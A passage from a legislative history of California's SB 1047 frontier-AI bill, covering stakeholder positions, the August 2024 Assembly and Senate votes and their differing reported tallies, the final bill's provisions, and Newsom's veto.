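The amendments restarted the 72-hour waiting period, so the Assembly could not vote before 25 August. Staff finished a floor analysis on 21 August and issued another on 23 August. The Legislature made no further changes, so both houses passed the 22 August version.

### Pelosi, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the U.S. House, came out against the bill on 16 August, the day after the committee vote, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". She sided with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written that the bill would harm smaller developers already at a disadvantage to large technology companies. Brice noted that Wiener was interested in Pelosi's seat in Congress and might one day run against her daughter for it. Pelosi's statement probably mattered more to Newsom than to the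 Assembly, where three quarters of the Democrats voted for the bill twelve days later.

On 21 August, OpenAI sent a letter opposing the bill, arguing that Congress should handle AI regulation and warning that companies would leave California. Wiener rejected the warning as a "tired argument", and at a news conference on 26 August he said the bill was "not going to in any way impede innovation".

On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. It welcomed the prospect of companies being more open about safety and investing more in reducing risk, but remained wary of broad enforcement and of the reporting requirements. In July, Anthropic had offered to support the bill if the Legislature made every change on its list, and this letter stopped short of that support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that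 the state needed some framework of this kind whether or not it was SB 1047, a position compatible with vetoing the bill and asking for a different one.

Elon Musk came out in support of the bill on 27 August, the day before the Assembly voted, saying it was a "tough call and will make some people upset" (Ghaffary 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*). His own company, xAI, was likely to train models large enough for the bill to cover.

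We can't easily show that any of the four changed a vote. No speaker on the Assembly floor mentioned them by name. Four speakers rejected the argument that California should wait for the federal government to act, and one of them also raised the worry that developers might leave, but business groups had been telling legislators to wait since the spring. Private lobbying may have had more influence. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had all registered lobbyists to work on the bill.

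### The Assembly vote on 28 August

The Assembly took up SB 1047 on the afternoon of 28 August. Steve Bennett, a Democrat from Ventura, presented the bill and called it "the lightest touch you could possibly come up with" (CalMatters, *Assembly Floor*, 2024). He said the companies had already promised to check their models, and the bill would stop them from putting off those checks when they were rushing to release a product.

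Jim Wood, a Democrat, admitted that he knew very little about AI and spoke instead about two health laws that California had passed without waiting for Congress. One protected patients from surprise medical bills, five years before the federal government did. The other dealt with payments that delay the sale of cheaper generic drugs. Federal regulators had known about the practice since 2010, but Washington had still not acted. These were better precedents than Wiener's favourite, net neutrality, in that one of them had come before a national law. But they had the same weakness, because neither depended on what happened outside California, as a rule about dangerous models would.

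Devon Mathis, a Republican, said he was sick of hearing that the bill would stop the growth of technology. He wanted large companies to follow some kind of rule before a power grid or a water system failed. Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democrat, read out part of the bill's definition of critical harm, including its reference to weapons that cause mass casualties, and said that was why he supported the bill.

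Al Muratsuchi, also a Democrat, told the Assembly he had taken notice when one of AI's "godfathers" called the technology a possible threat to all of humanity. He had met one of the bill's sponsors to ask whether it would drive developers out of California, though he did not say what the sponsor answered. He concluded that the state had to act because Congress would not.

No member spoke against the bill, but Bennett answered its opponents in his closing speech because he believed it was "a close bill". Some of his answers were accurate. The bill exempted small start-ups, and it required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nothing would go wrong.

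Other answers made the bill sound narrower than it was. Bennett said companies would be held accountable only after an actual catastrophe. Wiener had made a similar claim in committee, and it was still wrong after the August amendments. Bennett also told members that the bill had nothing to do with how other people used a developer's AI and applied only while the model was under the developer's control. That was true of the shutdown duty but not of the duty to guard against harm from modified copies, which open-weight developers still opposed.

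Bennett also said that small companies would benefit from CalCompute. He described it as a new organisation that the bill would create, although the August amendments had reduced it to a plan.

Wood then opened the roll. He called on members to vote eight times before closing it, instead of his usual three or four. The count at that point was 41 to 9, and the bill needed 41 votes to pass. After members added and changed votes, the official result was 48 to 16.

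FastDemocracy lists 48 yes votes, from 46 Democrats and two Republicans, Mathis and Marie Waldron. They included the Speaker, Robert Rivas, and the chairs of the three committees that had amended the bill, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Ash Kalra and Buffy Wicks. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo had written to Rivas nine days earlier to explain why they still opposed the bill.

| | Members | Yes | No, or did not vote |
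|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 62 | 46 | 16 |
| Republicans | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Vacant seat | 1 | | |
| Total | 80 | 48 | 31 members: 16 no, 15 not voting |

At least one Democrat voted no, since there were 16 noes and only 15 Republicans who could have cast them. If all 15 did, every member who did not vote was a Democrat. Two Democrats, Sabrina Cervantes and Liz Ortega, were away ill. The other 13 members who did not vote had answered the roll call that morning, so most of them probably withheld their votes to avoid choosing between Wiener and the bill's opponents.

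Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member who in June had questioned the cost of testing, was present on 28 August but did not vote yes. At a July 2025 hearing on Wiener's next AI bill, she explained to him that she had been concerned about the balance between safety and driving out innovation, according to CalMatters's transcript. She thought Newsom had made the same point in his veto message.

The bill Bennett had called "close" passed with seven more votes than it needed, but six fewer than the 54 required to override a veto. There were enough Democrats who had not voted yes to make up the difference, but only if they were willing to defy the governor on a bill they had just declined to support.

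### The Senate accepts the changes

The bill returned to the Senate the next day. In a speech of about 65 words, Wiener said that the Assembly had "significantly narrowed requirements imposed on developers". Nobody else asked to speak. The Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 votes to 9, according to the official history.

| Senate vote | Yes | No | Not voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 32 | 1 | 7 |
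| 29 August | 30 | 9 | 1 |

The bill received two fewer yes votes in the Senate in August than in May, and eight more no votes. CalMatters' *Senate Floor* gives the August result without names, so any change of sides has to be inferred from the totals. In May, Shannon Grove cast the only no vote and seven senators did not vote. Those eight senators could account for at most eight of the nine noes in August, so at least one senator must have moved from yes to no.

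Rosilicie Ochoa Bogh and Scott Wilk, the only Republicans who had voted for the bill in May, were probably the two senators who switched from yes to no. By late August the Senate had 31 Democrats and nine Republicans, because Marie Alvarado-Gil had left the Democrats for the Republicans that month. The nine votes against the bill would fit a party-line vote. The Senate also divided 30 to 9 that day on Wiener's bill about collecting health data on sexual orientation and gender identity, and on a bill about training workers for federally funded projects. If the Republicans voted together, then Brian Dahle, Brian Jones, Janet Nguyen, Roger Niello, Kelly Seyarto and Alvarado-Gil, who had not voted in May, also voted no.

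The one piece of evidence against this reading is that Senator Scott Wiener's office called the August vote "bipartisan" in a press release, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. But the release repeats most of the previous day's announcement about the Assembly vote, in which two Republicans voted yes, so the word may have been left over from it.

None of these senators gave a reason on the floor. The closest to one on record is Niello's doubt in April that one state could prevent harms that cross borders. The bill's wording is unlikely to explain their votes, since most of the changes after May had made it easier on developers. The timing and breadth of the opposition are more plausible explanations. Most of the organised opposition had formed after the May vote, and by late August start-ups, investors, OpenAI and prominent Democrats in Congress were all against the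 bill. A Republican who had doubts about regulating business would then have been joining a broad opposition by voting no.

The vote also came in the last three days of the session, when senators were voting along party lines on many bills, though not on every AI bill. Earlier that day the Senate had passed Josh Becker's SB 942, on identifying AI-generated content, by 34 votes to 2.

### Why early reports gave other totals

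News reports and press releases from those two days contain several different results.

| Source | Assembly, 28 August | Senate, 29 August |
|---|---|---|
| Count announced on the floor | 41–9 | 29–9 |
| Wiener's press release | 49–15 | 29–9 |
| Official history | 48–16 | 30–9 |

The differences arise because the presiding officer in the Assembly usually closes the roll soon after a bill has its majority, and members who have not voted then add their votes. The California Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), the official record, has much larger totals than Wood read out for other bills that day. He announced 41 to 0 on a bill about restoring a former surname after divorce, and the Journal records 77 to 0. On a bill about state hospitals, he announced 42 to 0 and the Journal records 74 to 2.

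Ghaffary's story, published on the evening of the vote, gave the announced count of 41 to 9. That count understated participation, because 14 more members voted afterwards, seven on each side. It also showed the bill passing with no votes to spare, but many other bills that day had only slightly more than 41 votes when Wood closed the roll. The eight calls for votes are better evidence that supporters had to work for a majority.

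Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The official count is 48 to 16, so one member switching from yes to no would account for the difference. Members may change their votes after the result if their colleagues do not object, and the Journal records several such changes on other bills that day. In the Senate, the yes count rose from 29 to 30 because one more member voted yes after the announcement.

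### The final text

The final version of the bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write, follow and publish a safety and security protocol, with redactions where necessary. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm, keep records of its tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not go ahead if an unreasonable risk remained. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year, send the Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance, report safety incidents within 72 hours and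 not retaliate against whistleblowers. Cloud companies had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but could win penalties from a developer under the safety rules only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or had created an imminent risk to public safety. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the state's regulations and guidance, and a consortium would plan CalCompute if a budget funded it.

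These provisions would have taken effect in stages.

| Date | What would have started |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Duties on developers and cloud companies; whistleblower protections; lawsuits for injunctions and damages |
| 1 January 2026 | Penalties on developers for safety violations; yearly audits; the Board; deadline for the CalCompute plan, if funded |
| 1 January 2027 | Deadline for the first state regulations on compute thresholds and audits, and for safety guidance |

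Press accounts of the final bill contained two errors. Brice reported penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, but those limits applied to cloud companies and auditors, with a ceiling of $10 million for related violations. Developers faced penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For the $174 million model in the worked example from June, the maximums would have been $17.4 million and about $52 million. Ghaffary wrote that developers would have to submit their models to outside testing. Developers could run all the tests themselves, but the bill required an outside auditor to check whether they had complied.

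Governors would have had a large say in how the law worked. They would have appointed five of the Board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and could have chosen its executive officer. The Government Operations Agency, which would have written the regulations, also answers to the governor. From 2027, a governor who thought the compute threshold was badly chosen could have influenced a new one, but not the $100 million condition.

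The bill also deferred to federal law, and its safety duties did not apply where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency. In July Anthropic had asked the Legislature to exclude American military and intelligence operations from the definition of critical harm. The contract clause may have partly addressed that concern, but it would not have helped a company whose contract had no conflicting terms.

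One definition in the final text had a gap that could have caused trouble in court. A fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1,000 to remove its refusals was neither a covered model nor a derivative. Critics and supporters of open-weight models had been arguing about such cheap modifications for months.

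The drafters almost certainly did not mean to leave those copies out. They probably attached the new $10 million minimum, which was meant to decide who became a new developer, to the wrong half of the rule. A court could have worked around the mistake, because the bill told courts to interpret it liberally, required developers to test for the risks of later modifications, and covered harms that the original model had "materially enabled". But a developer's lawyers would certainly have argued that the text excluded those copies.

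### The bill reaches the governor

After the Senate's vote on 29 August, the bill went to the clerks who prepare final copies. They had a heavy workload, since the Senate alone had dealt with 107 bills that day. The enrolled version of SB 1047 is dated 3 September, and the Legislature presented it to Newsom at 3 p.m. on 9 September. His deadline was 30 September regardless of when the bill arrived, which left him three weeks. He had not said what he would do. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, one of the sponsors, had publicly urged him to sign it after the Assembly vote, while the eight members of Congress and the industry coalition had asked him to veto it.

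Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. The Legislature did not override the veto, and the bill's official history ends with "Consideration of Governor's veto pending". A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), calls it "much narrower than its predecessor" because it relies on public disclosure by the largest developers.
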